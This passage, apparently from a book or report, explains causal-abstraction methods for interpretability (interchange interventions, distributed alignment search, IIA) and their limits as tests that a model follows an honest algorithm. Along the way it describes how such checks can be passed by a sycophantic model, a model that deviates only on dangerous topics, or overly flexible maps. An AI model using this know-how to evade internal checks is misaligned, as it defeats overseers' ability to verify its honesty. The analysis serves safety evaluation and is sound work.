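A small wiring mistake shows what interchange interventions add to behavioural tests. Suppose an engineer copies the hand-built network but swaps the connections of the second and third inputs. The copy compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, so it never compares the objects within either pair. It still answers all 16 inputs made of 0s and 1s correctly, because with either pairing the answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even.

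The experiment from the table exposes the mistake. In the miswired copy, the inputs (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same values of h₁ and h₂, so the answer stays "yes" when those values are swapped, whereas the circuit predicts "no".

The copy would still fail if we chose different groups of hidden units. The inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both set every hidden unit to 0, but the two values in the left pair differ in the first input and match in the second. The hidden layers therefore do not determine B₁.

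The difference matters when the inputs can take a third value. On (0, 1, 0, 2), neither pair matches, so the right answer is "yes". The original network has a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 1 − 2.97 = −1.97 and the answer "yes". The copy compares 0 with 0 and 1 with 2, which gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer "no". The engineer could have detected the difference with an interchange intervention on familiar inputs, before anyone tried an unfamiliar one. Such early detection is the main attraction of a mechanism-based target, though here it depended on having a specific circuit to compare the network with.

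### Rotating the state first

Training rarely produces a layout as neat as the hand-built one. If a trained network encodes a variable along a direction that runs across many units, no grouping of whole units can isolate it.

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates the problem with a tiny model that computes "x₁ and x₂", giving 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. It stores the inputs in two units after rotating them by 20 degrees. To two decimal places,

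y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂,
y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The output rule computes 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂, which undoes the rotation and gives x₁ + x₂. It then checks whether this sum is exactly 2.

Suppose a researcher guesses that y₁ stands for x₁. She takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and copies the source's y₁ into the base run. If she were right, the model would now behave as if both inputs were 1. But both units hold 0.94, the sum is about 1.77, and the output is 0.

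She can get the right result by undoing the rotation before the swap. The base state becomes (0, 1) again. She replaces its first number with the source's 1, which gives (1, 1), and rotates back to (1.28, 0.60). The sum is now 2 and the output is 1. This procedure is called a distributed interchange intervention, because the variable it changes is distributed over several units.

Undoing the rotation is an example of a translation, which re-describes the state in a way that lets the original be recovered exactly. Geiger and colleagues combine translation with grouping, which does lose information, in their definition of implementation, under which a network implements an algorithm if some permitted translation of the network has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. They report that in a network trained on the pair-comparison task, researchers could not find any sets of units that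 matched B₁ and B₂, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal both.

### Distributed alignment search

A real layer may have thousands of units, so nobody can guess the rotation. Distributed alignment search finds one by training. The result is an alignment map, which specifies the parts of the network's state that stand for each variable of the algorithm. (The word "alignment" here has nothing to do with AI alignment.) The search goes as follows:

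1. Researchers choose an algorithm, such as the pair-comparison circuit, and a layer where they expect to find its intermediate variables.
2. They start from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation space. They reserve some of the rotated coordinates for B₁ and others for B₂, and may leave the rest unassigned.
3. They run the network on a base input and a source input and rotate the layer's activations in each run.
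4. They replace the base's B₁ coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
5. They make the matching swap in the algorithm. Its output is the target answer for this trial.
6. They adjust the rotation slightly, by gradient descent, so that the network's output moves towards the target answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. After many trials, they measure how well the final rotation works on new combinations of inputs.

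The usual measure is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, swapping changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

A high IIA can be misleading without a baseline for comparison. The model that computes "x₁ and x₂" has four inputs, which give 16 combinations of base and source. If the researcher keeps her wrong guess and swaps y₁, the model still gives the predicted output in 13 of the 16 cases, an IIA of 81%. With the correct rotation, the IIA is 100%. The wrong guess does well because the predicted output is 0 in 12 of the cases, so a model that always gave 0 would score 75%.

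IIA is also an average that depends on which interventions the researchers sample. A system could follow the algorithm in ordinary conversations and depart from it only when someone asks about a dangerous topic. If such conversations were rare in the sample, the average would barely change. Beckers and colleagues proposed measuring the largest mismatch instead. The journal version of the longer paper, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leaves the choice of measure open, but remarks that some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons. That seems right for an alignment target, although a worst case over all possible inputs is much harder to establish than an average over a sample.

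Because the search is a form of training, it can overfit. It might find a rotation that works only on the inputs used in the search. Geiger and colleagues note that this danger grows as search methods become more powerful.

### A circuit that passes too easily

Nothing in the definition of a translation requires it to be a rotation. Geiger and colleagues show what can go wrong with a second circuit for the same task:

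- D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, in a single step.
- C copies D₂.

D₁ plays no part in producing the answer. Changing it leaves C the same, whereas changing B₁ in the original circuit always changes C. The second circuit also has no variable that holds the result of comparing the right pair. By any ordinary standard, this circuit does not follow the three-step procedure.

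It does follow the procedure under a suitable translation. Let B₁ equal D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, because we can recover D₂ by checking whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. B₂ also has the right value on every input, since the final answer equals the result for the left pair exactly when the right pair matches.

Setting B₁ to 1 in the original circuit leaves B₂ to follow its usual rule, so the answer then depends only on whether the right pair matches. To reproduce this intervention in the second circuit, an experimenter has to set D₁ to 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares A₃ with A₄, which no part of that circuit did before.

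Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count this as implementation in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use the translation to control the circuit. But they doubt that it explains much. If a child solved the task the way the second circuit does, they would hesitate to explain her success by saying that she represents whether the two faces have the same expression. A good explanation should predict what she will do with new material, such as a pair of arrows that point up or down. A child who compares each pair separately only has to learn to tell the arrows apart.

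The minimal sense is too permissive for an alignment target. A target that allowed such translations could count a model as basing its answers on a truth-tracking unit even though changing that unit alone changed none of its answers. The problem extends beyond odd circuits, since Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with no limit on translations and under mild assumptions, any network implements any algorithm that solves its task.

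One remedy is to allow only rotations, or more generally only linear translations. This excludes the translation above, which is not linear. Some evidence also supports the restriction. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located by linear methods helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They also know of no case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable in a non-linear way.

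The restriction could still exclude too much. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store them in "onion" representations, where a symbol's identity determines a direction and its place in the sequence determines the order of magnitude. No rotation separates these representations. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues for this reason that the theory should not assume linearity, and that experiments should settle whether a particular way of dividing up a network is useful. This is sensible for a theory, but a target has to specify in advance which translations count, because otherwise a developer whose model failed could keep trying more flexible ones until it passed.

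### What a target can require

With these definitions, a mechanism-based target can leave out particular circuits. It specifies a simple causal model, with its variables and the paths between them. It also specifies which translations are permitted, which interventions and inputs to test, and how closely the results must agree. Each new network gets its own alignment map, while the rest of the target stays the same.

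Many networks can meet the same target of this kind. Doubling all the weights into the first hidden layer of the hand-built network doubles a, b and the output, but doesn't change the answers or the effects of interchange interventions. A network that stores the two comparisons along rotated directions can also pass. The miswired copy fails, although it gives the same answers on the 16 original inputs. Developers can use failed interchange interventions as a training signal to push a network towards the required structure.

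For the honesty requirement, the simple model might have one variable for what the system computes to be true and another for what the listener wants to hear. Only the first would affect the content of the answer. Suppose a user hopes to hear that his unsound business plan is sound. If researchers swap in the value of the first variable from a run about a sound plan, the verdict should change to "sound". If they swap in the value of the second from a run where the user has no preference, the verdict should stay the same.

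The target should not require the truth variable to be correct. Geiger and colleagues hold that part of a system represents something only if the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can be wrong. In the pair-comparison circuit, setting B₂ to 0 when the right pair matches makes the final answer wrong too. An honest system that misjudges a business plan should likewise report its mistaken judgment to the user.

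The definitions do not determine how detailed the simple model should be. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation. The pair-comparison circuit therefore remains a correct abstraction of the hand-built network if we drop B₁ and B₂ and keep only the rule from the four inputs to the answer. But on inputs of 0 and 1, that rule is also a correct abstraction of the miswired copy. A target distinguishes the two networks only if its author decides that the intermediate comparisons matter and includes them in the simple model.

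## An exclusive-or network with tens of thousands of valid explanations

The designers of the hand-built network for comparing pairs chose its weights to follow a known algorithm. With a trained network, researchers have to find the algorithm, and more than one may pass their tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many pass, using networks small enough for a computer to list and check every candidate explanation.

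Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and a single output. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

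### Circuit first or algorithm first

Some researchers first locate a circuit that can do the job by itself, and then work out what its parts compute. Méloux and colleagues deleted units and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining network. If it gave the same answers as the full network on all the test inputs, they counted it as a perfect circuit.

They then tried to read each unit of a perfect circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each reading needs a cut-off, so that activations above it count as 1 and those below it count as 0. The readings must also be consistent, meaning that a unit's gate, applied to the values read from the units that feed into it, gives the value read from the unit itself.

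Other researchers start with the algorithm. They write down a formula that computes exclusive-or and look for units that could represent its intermediate values. They test each mapping from variables to units by its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), and a mapping is perfect if its IIA is 100% for every variable. Méloux and colleagues counted only what they call minimal mappings, which are perfect mappings not contained in a larger one.

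The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. This count excludes readings that only swap the labels 0 and 1, and it is probably too low because the search left out gates spread over several units. The algorithm-first search covered only two candidate algorithms. Both fitted, with 159 perfect minimal mappings between them.

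### Two readings of one circuit

The paper lists individual readings for a second exclusive-or network of the same size, which has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. One of these circuits has 24 readings and uses two units from the first hidden layer, here called p and q, and two from the second, r and s. The table shows the units' values under one choice of cut-offs.

| | Both inputs 0 | One input 1 | Both inputs 1 |
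|---|---|---|---|
| p (cut-off −0.003) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| q (cut-off 0.693) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (cut-off 0.151) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s (cut-off 0.987) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here p means "not both" and q means "neither". Unit s is 1 when p is 1 and q is 0, and r is 1 in all other cases. Two of the 24 readings agree on all of this and disagree about the last step:

- The answer is the opposite of r, and s plays no part.
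- The answer is a copy of s, and r plays no part.

Both readings pass because r and s always have opposite values. Two units could take four combinations of values, but the inputs produce only two of them. The output gate has to be correct for those two and can output anything for the other two, so four different gates pass, and all four are on the paper's list.

Changing r while leaving s alone would flip the answer under the first reading but not under the second. The circuit-first tests never include this intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through an even simpler case, in which two units A and B each copy the input and the output is "A or B". Either unit is enough by itself, so the circuits {A} and {B} both reproduce the behaviour. They are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Intervening on single units rules out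 both. When the input is 0, setting B to 1 makes the network output 1, but the circuit {A} still outputs 0. Setting A to 1 rules out {B} in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

Another 12 of the 24 readings use different cut-offs for p and q. With a cut-off of 0.321 instead of −0.003, p means "neither" instead of "not both", and q means "not both" instead of "neither". This disagreement seems less serious, because both units seem to encode how many inputs are 1. Each unit's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A variable with only two values has to merge two of these three cases. If the rules allowed variables with three values, there would be no need to choose which cases to merge.

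Interventions can still leave more than one explanation. The algorithm-first search uses them, and on this second network it found perfect mappings for four of 56 formulas. Two of the four are arguably the same formula, since swapping 0 and 1 in the intermediate values turns "not both, and at least one" into "not (both or neither)". But each of the other two has a variable that could be located in either r or s, with a perfect fit under interchange interventions in both cases.

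### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the search only covered circuits that omit at least 30% of the network's components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

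Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which have to use the same units for many tasks.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 units, then three layers of three units and an output. They could not enumerate circuits in the whole network, but its last few layers alone contain 3,209 valid circuits. Any circuit for the whole network has to continue through those layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This is limited evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched is as small as the exclusive-or networks.

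### Interventions through inactive pathways

A related dispute concerns distributed alignment search, which learns the direction to swap. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect by using a pathway that is inactive in normal operation, in which case the swap creates the variable it was supposed to find.

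The toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which weights the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the swap moved half of this difference into the second unit, which no input activates. The resulting output wrongly makes it look as if the network keeps its input in the first two units.

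Makelov and colleagues report the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the model relies partly on the order of the names. They searched for a direction carrying name order in a block of units that earlier work had found to contribute little. Swapping the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the whole block strengthened the preference by 8%. In the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, the same three swaps reduced the preference by 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%, so the direction learned there passed the same checks.

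In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that these are ordinary facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They also note that the swap in GPT-2's block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a small effect still matters because several components often contribute to one signal.

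The reply's main argument concerns a test that removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output. Wu and colleagues apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and only 20% of the effect survives. That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. By the same calculation, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit. If we rescale the remaining parts to length 1, both directions keep their full effect. The test therefore does not single out the suspect direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling, and Wu and colleagues seem to be right on this point.

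Makelov and colleagues are less clearly right about GPT-2. They concede that the distinction in their toy example is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the suspect direction the one that carries the signal. They also concede that a "true" explanation is hard to define, and that the block in GPT-2 might contain two real signals that cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because they could still find such directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

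Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more useful check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. In the toy network, swapping the suspect direction raises the output by 4, swapping the direction (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) lowers it by 4, and swapping the third unit raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, the same as the effect of swapping the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. A learned variable is suspect if swapping it has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, and the direction in GPT-2's block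 exceeds the whole-state effect by a wide margin.

### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation needn't be unique, as long as it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. They interpret the dispute over inactive pathways this way, since directions found by distributed alignment search do permit control. This view is reasonable if the purpose is to steer a model. But an alignment target also has to support predictions about untested situations, where the two readings of r and s could lead to different predictions. Control through an inactive pathway is even less reassuring, because it doesn't show what the network uses without intervention.

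Preferring the simplest explanation may not settle which one to accept. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. They distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it.

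The toy networks may also be unrepresentative. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. Work from 2026 suggests that it persists, though it may be milder than the counts imply. The interchangeable circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* came from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Connections found with rare words also worked for common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the 75 circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The method did detect the difference in a control experiment on small models trained to follow two different rules.

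Other studies are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which considers circuits as evidence for regulators, varied seven analytic choices and reported that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in language models from three families and found that alternative groups are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

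The level of description also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are consistent across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input.

### A target that names one algorithm

Suppose a target requires a network to follow algorithm A. If A only has to fit under some permitted mapping, a network can pass even when algorithm B, which the developer would have rejected, fits equally well. If A must be the only explanation that fits, almost none of the networks in the study by Méloux and colleagues could pass.

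A more practical target would include interventions that reveal the differences that matter. For the honesty requirement, the difference is whether a verdict depends on what the network computes to be true or on what the user hopes to hear. If most users in the test conversations hope for the right answer, these two variables will nearly always agree, and testers will struggle to tell which one the verdict copies. They would have to include conversations in which the variables disagree. They should also compare each swap of a variable with a swap of the whole layer, in case the variable they have found does nothing in ordinary use.

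## Matching an algorithm to untrained language models

Distributed alignment search usually looks for a rotation of a layer's activations, but causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation of them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently flexible alignment map of this kind can match a network to any algorithm for its task. They then trained such maps and found near-perfect matches, even for language models whose weights were still random.

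### The theorem

Take a network that performs some task and any algorithm that performs the same task. Under five assumptions, each layer has a reversible map such that every interchange intervention on the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100%. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. This holds for text, because there are only finitely many strings of any given length.
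2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. Some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Each variable needs a unit of its own, and each layer needs at least one unit to spare.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

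The second assumption excludes some networks. The miswired copy of the pair-comparison network still fails, because its hidden layers lose the result for the left pair and no map can recover it. Language models are harder to exclude this way. Most current ones are transformers, and Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1.

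### Why a flexible map can match any algorithm

To illustrate the proof, suppose a network for the pair-comparison task meets all five assumptions. We number the 16 inputs, so that (1, 0, 0, 1) is number 9 and (1, 1, 0, 0) is number 12. We then re-describe a layer's activations with three coordinates, one for B₁, one for B₂ and one spare, and make each coordinate a copy of the input's number. The states on these two inputs become (9, 9, 9) and (12, 12, 12). To read B₁, we look up the input with that number and check whether its left pair matches.

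Now we swap B₁ from input 12 into a run on input 9, which gives (12, 9, 9). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The circuit predicts "no", because B₁ is now 1 and B₂ is still 0. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer "no", so we let (12, 9, 9) stand for those.

A different algorithm might store a copy of the first object instead of B₁. The first object is 1 in both inputs, so under this algorithm the same swap leaves the answer at "yes". We can match the network to this algorithm by mapping the swapped combination to activations that make the network answer "yes". The unchanged network then matches both algorithms.

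The general proof does this layer by layer. The swapped combinations are countable, but uncountably many activation states produce each output, so every combination can have its own state and the map stays reversible. In effect, the map contains a table with the right answer to every intervention, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into that answer.

When the maps between algorithm and network are unrestricted, a mechanism-based target tests little more than behaviour. A network passes if it gives the right answers, has enough capacity and loses no information, whatever procedure it follows. If the truth never conflicts with what the listener wants to hear in the test questions, an honest algorithm and a flattering one both match any model that answers correctly and meets the other assumptions.

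### Learning the map in small networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Nobody could write out the table for a large network, and a map that researchers train on examples might never come close to it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map on the pair-comparison task:

- The identity map leaves the activations as they are and searches for the best groups of units.
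- A linear map rotates or reflects the activations first, as distributed alignment search normally does.
- A non-linear map passes the activations through a second neural network that can also run exactly backwards. Extra layers and units make it more flexible.

The network had three hidden layers of 16 units, each object was a list of four numbers, and the trained network answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the usual procedure's IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original study of distributed alignment search. A ten-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA in all three layers, so the drop depended on the map as well as the network and cannot by itself show where the network keeps the two comparisons. With random weights, the most flexible maps still reached over 80% in the best of five runs.

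For one algorithm, IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, about what guessing would give. This algorithm stores a copy of the first object and computes everything else in a single step. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist here too. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map could memorise 1,000 interventions with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the examples it was trained on.

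No two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations, so the network had kept the information. But some of the activations were very close together. In the third layer, the closest states with the same two comparison results were about 45 times closer than the closest states with different results, whereas the ratio among the inputs themselves was about 2. The map probably lacked the capacity to separate such states. This is mildly reassuring, because it means that a test using a flexible map of limited size can still rule out an algorithm.

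A second task gives a harder test, because the experimenters knew which procedure the network followed. It has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. There are two natural procedures:

- Check whether the left and middle pairs both match, check whether the middle and right pairs both match, and answer "yes" if either check succeeds.
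- Check whether the middle pair matches, check whether either outer pair matches, and answer "yes" if both checks succeed.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first procedure, using interchange interventions as a training signal. In the layer where they had placed the variables, the first procedure reached near-perfect IIA with linear maps, and the second reached about 75%. In a network trained on the second procedure, the first reached about 65% with linear maps. With non-linear maps, the difference between the procedures almost disappeared in both networks.

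These results matter more for alignment targets than the ones from random networks. A developer would never submit a random network for approval, but might well submit one that gives the right answers by the wrong procedure. The non-linear maps failed to distinguish such a network from one that uses the right procedure. The experiment somewhat favours simple maps, because training put each variable in a chosen set of units. A network that learned the same procedure without this guidance might have stored the variables in a form that linear maps miss.

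### Near-perfect scores from random weights

The language-model experiments used the indirect object task, the name-completion task from the dispute over GPT-2. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The answer is the second name introduced if the order is ABAB, as in "John and Mary … John gave a drink to Mary", and the first if it is ABBA.

Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved during training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the algorithm matched all four models almost perfectly when their weights were random and the map was an eight-layer non-linear one at the middle layer. It matched the two smaller models less well after training than before.

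The largest model became able to do the task around training step 3,000. The eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. A four-layer map did nearly as well, except for a dip at step 1,000. The algorithm became easier to find as the model learned, with one- and two-layer maps reaching perfect IIA only later in training and linear maps approaching it only in the fully trained model.

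When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, each with different random starting weights, they could not find a good map for one version that had learned the task. They suspect they trained the map poorly. These maps were generally awkward to train, because IIA could stay low for thousands of steps and then jump.

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not predict the results for untrained models. It could not guarantee a perfect match for them anyway, because a swap between identical inputs leaves the model's own answer unchanged, and that answer is often wrong if the model can't do the task. A near-perfect score is possible only because nearly all the trials swap something between different inputs, which lets the map steer the model to the right name.

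A target can exclude untrained models by including trials without a swap. But if a map can supply a procedure that an untrained model lacks, it can do the same for a trained model, and the added trials would not detect this because a trained model would pass them. A high IIA is therefore not enough to tell whether the procedure came from the model or from the map.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

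Philosophers faced a similar problem in asking what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Putnam argued in 1988 that if the standard is permissive, ordinary objects run every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B once a minute for four minutes. Over the same period, a rock changes slightly, passing through physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. Searle similarly suggested in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

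These arguments place very few constraints on the mapping and, as Geiger and colleagues point out, treat the state of the whole system as a single undivided unit. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an object runs a computation only if it breaks down into suitable parts whose causal relations mirror those between the parts of the computation. These relations must also hold in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test because nothing about it determines what would have happened if the automaton had started in state B.

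Many philosophers thought causal requirements of this kind solved the problem. Causal abstraction includes them, since every intervention must have the right effect. But the theorem brings back a version of the problem, because a flexible map also lets researchers redefine what counts as a part. If the parts must be the network's own units, Chalmers's reply blocks the construction, but it also rules out the trained pair-comparison network, in which researchers could find the variables only after a rotation.

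The theorem is weaker than Putnam's claim in one respect, because it requires the network to give the right output for every input and keep its inputs distinct, whereas Putnam's claim applies even to a rock, which doesn't answer questions. Under the theorem, the choice between algorithms that agree on every input is still trivial, which is the choice a mechanism-based target is supposed to make.

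### Whether linear maps are the answer

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps can miss structure that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they will find structure in any network, even an untrained one.

The evidence that linear maps miss much in large language models is weaker than it may seem. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can isolate it by reserving two coordinates for the day instead of one. Geiger and colleagues therefore count such features as linear but multidimensional. They also mention a network trained on the board game Othello, whose representation of the board first appeared non-linear, although later work read it linearly. The "onion"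 representations in small recurrent networks remain a clear example of non-linear features.

The harm from missing a variable depends on the target. If the target requires a structure to be present, such as a truth variable that controls the verdict, an overly simple map may lead the developer to reject an honest model, which is a setback but fairly safe. If the target requires a structure to be absent, an overly simple map is dangerous, because a linear search may miss a non-linear influence from the user's hopes. The honesty requirement has both parts, so restricting the map may be safe for one part and dangerous for the other.

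Researchers had a similar debate about probes trained on activations. A powerful enough probe can memorise the property instead of finding it in the network. One response was to check how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels, and another was to report accuracy together with the probe's complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

The complexity of the matching map is still informative. In the largest Pythia model, the map needed fewer layers as training went on, and the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to conclude from this that the model encodes the order of the names linearly, but they say they cannot justify the conclusion formally. They also note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They recommend deciding case by case how complex a map to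 allow, but an alignment target has to settle this in advance.

### New names and new topics

Another way to limit the map is to test it on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The map in the proof works like a lookup table, so it has entries only for the inputs used to build it.

In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names in the two sets, and could no longer find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still matched perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well. The paper's discussion mentions only that the map failed to generalise, but the appendix shows that it failed only for the random model. The full result is therefore much more favourable to causal abstraction than the discussion suggests, though it comes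 from one model and one task.

Testing on new inputs is not always enough. In the pair-comparison experiment, the testers drew fresh objects at random for the test, and the random network still exceeded 80%. The maps that matched a network to the wrong procedure on the three-pair task also passed a test on fresh examples. The test with names differed because it included a kind of material absent from the map's training data. An alignment target needs a test that also exposes the wrong procedure in a trained network, and nobody has shown that this kind would.

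Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about what a network computes are best studied through generalisation and prediction. Their discussion of errors shows why a perfect score may be the wrong aim. Suppose a network follows the pair-comparison circuit except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but the simpler one may predict more about new inputs and lets us describe the exception as a mistake. A flexible map can also hide the exception, so an IIA of 97% with a simple map may be better evidence than 100% with a complex one.

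### Stating what a test can distinguish

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), proposes that researchers specify three things with any claim about a network's internals: the estimand, which is the exact quantity the claim is about; the class of interventions that would measure it; and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. In these terms, the theorem shows that when the maps have no limits, the equivalence class contains every algorithm for the task that fits into the network.

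The equivalence class of explanations depends on what experimenters can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. The class also doesn't have to shrink to a single explanation, because different purposes need different amounts of detail. Researchers need to isolate individual elements to edit one piece of a model's knowledge, but to steer its behaviour, they may only need to find the group of coordinates that carries a concept, without knowing what each coordinate does.

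The honesty requirement seems to need only the weaker kind of knowledge. The network can arrange the coordinates that carry what it computes to be true in any way, as long as none of them also carries what the user hopes to hear. A test that allows mixing within each of these two groups of coordinates, but not between them, would be enough.

Researchers rarely state such limits. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of the claims to assert more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out its explanation. They want authors to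 list those assumptions, stress-test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Near-perfect IIA from a random language model illustrates their complaint that researchers treat validation as identification.

Before the test, an alignment target has to specify the algorithm, the kind of map, the map's maximum size, and the examples developers may train the map on. The test examples should be of a different kind. If the map is trained on conversations about business plans, testers could use medical questions. They should also include trials without a swap.

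The target also needs control models that the permitted maps should fail to match to the honest algorithm. One is a copy of the model under test with random weights. A more demanding control gives the same answers as an honest model in the test conversations but is known to base them on what the user hopes to hear. If the permitted maps also match the honest algorithm to this second control, they are too flexible for the target, however well they score on the model under test.

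## Networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

A mechanism-based target would carry over easily to new models if training always produced the same mechanism. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) claimed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, an idea now known as the universality hypothesis.

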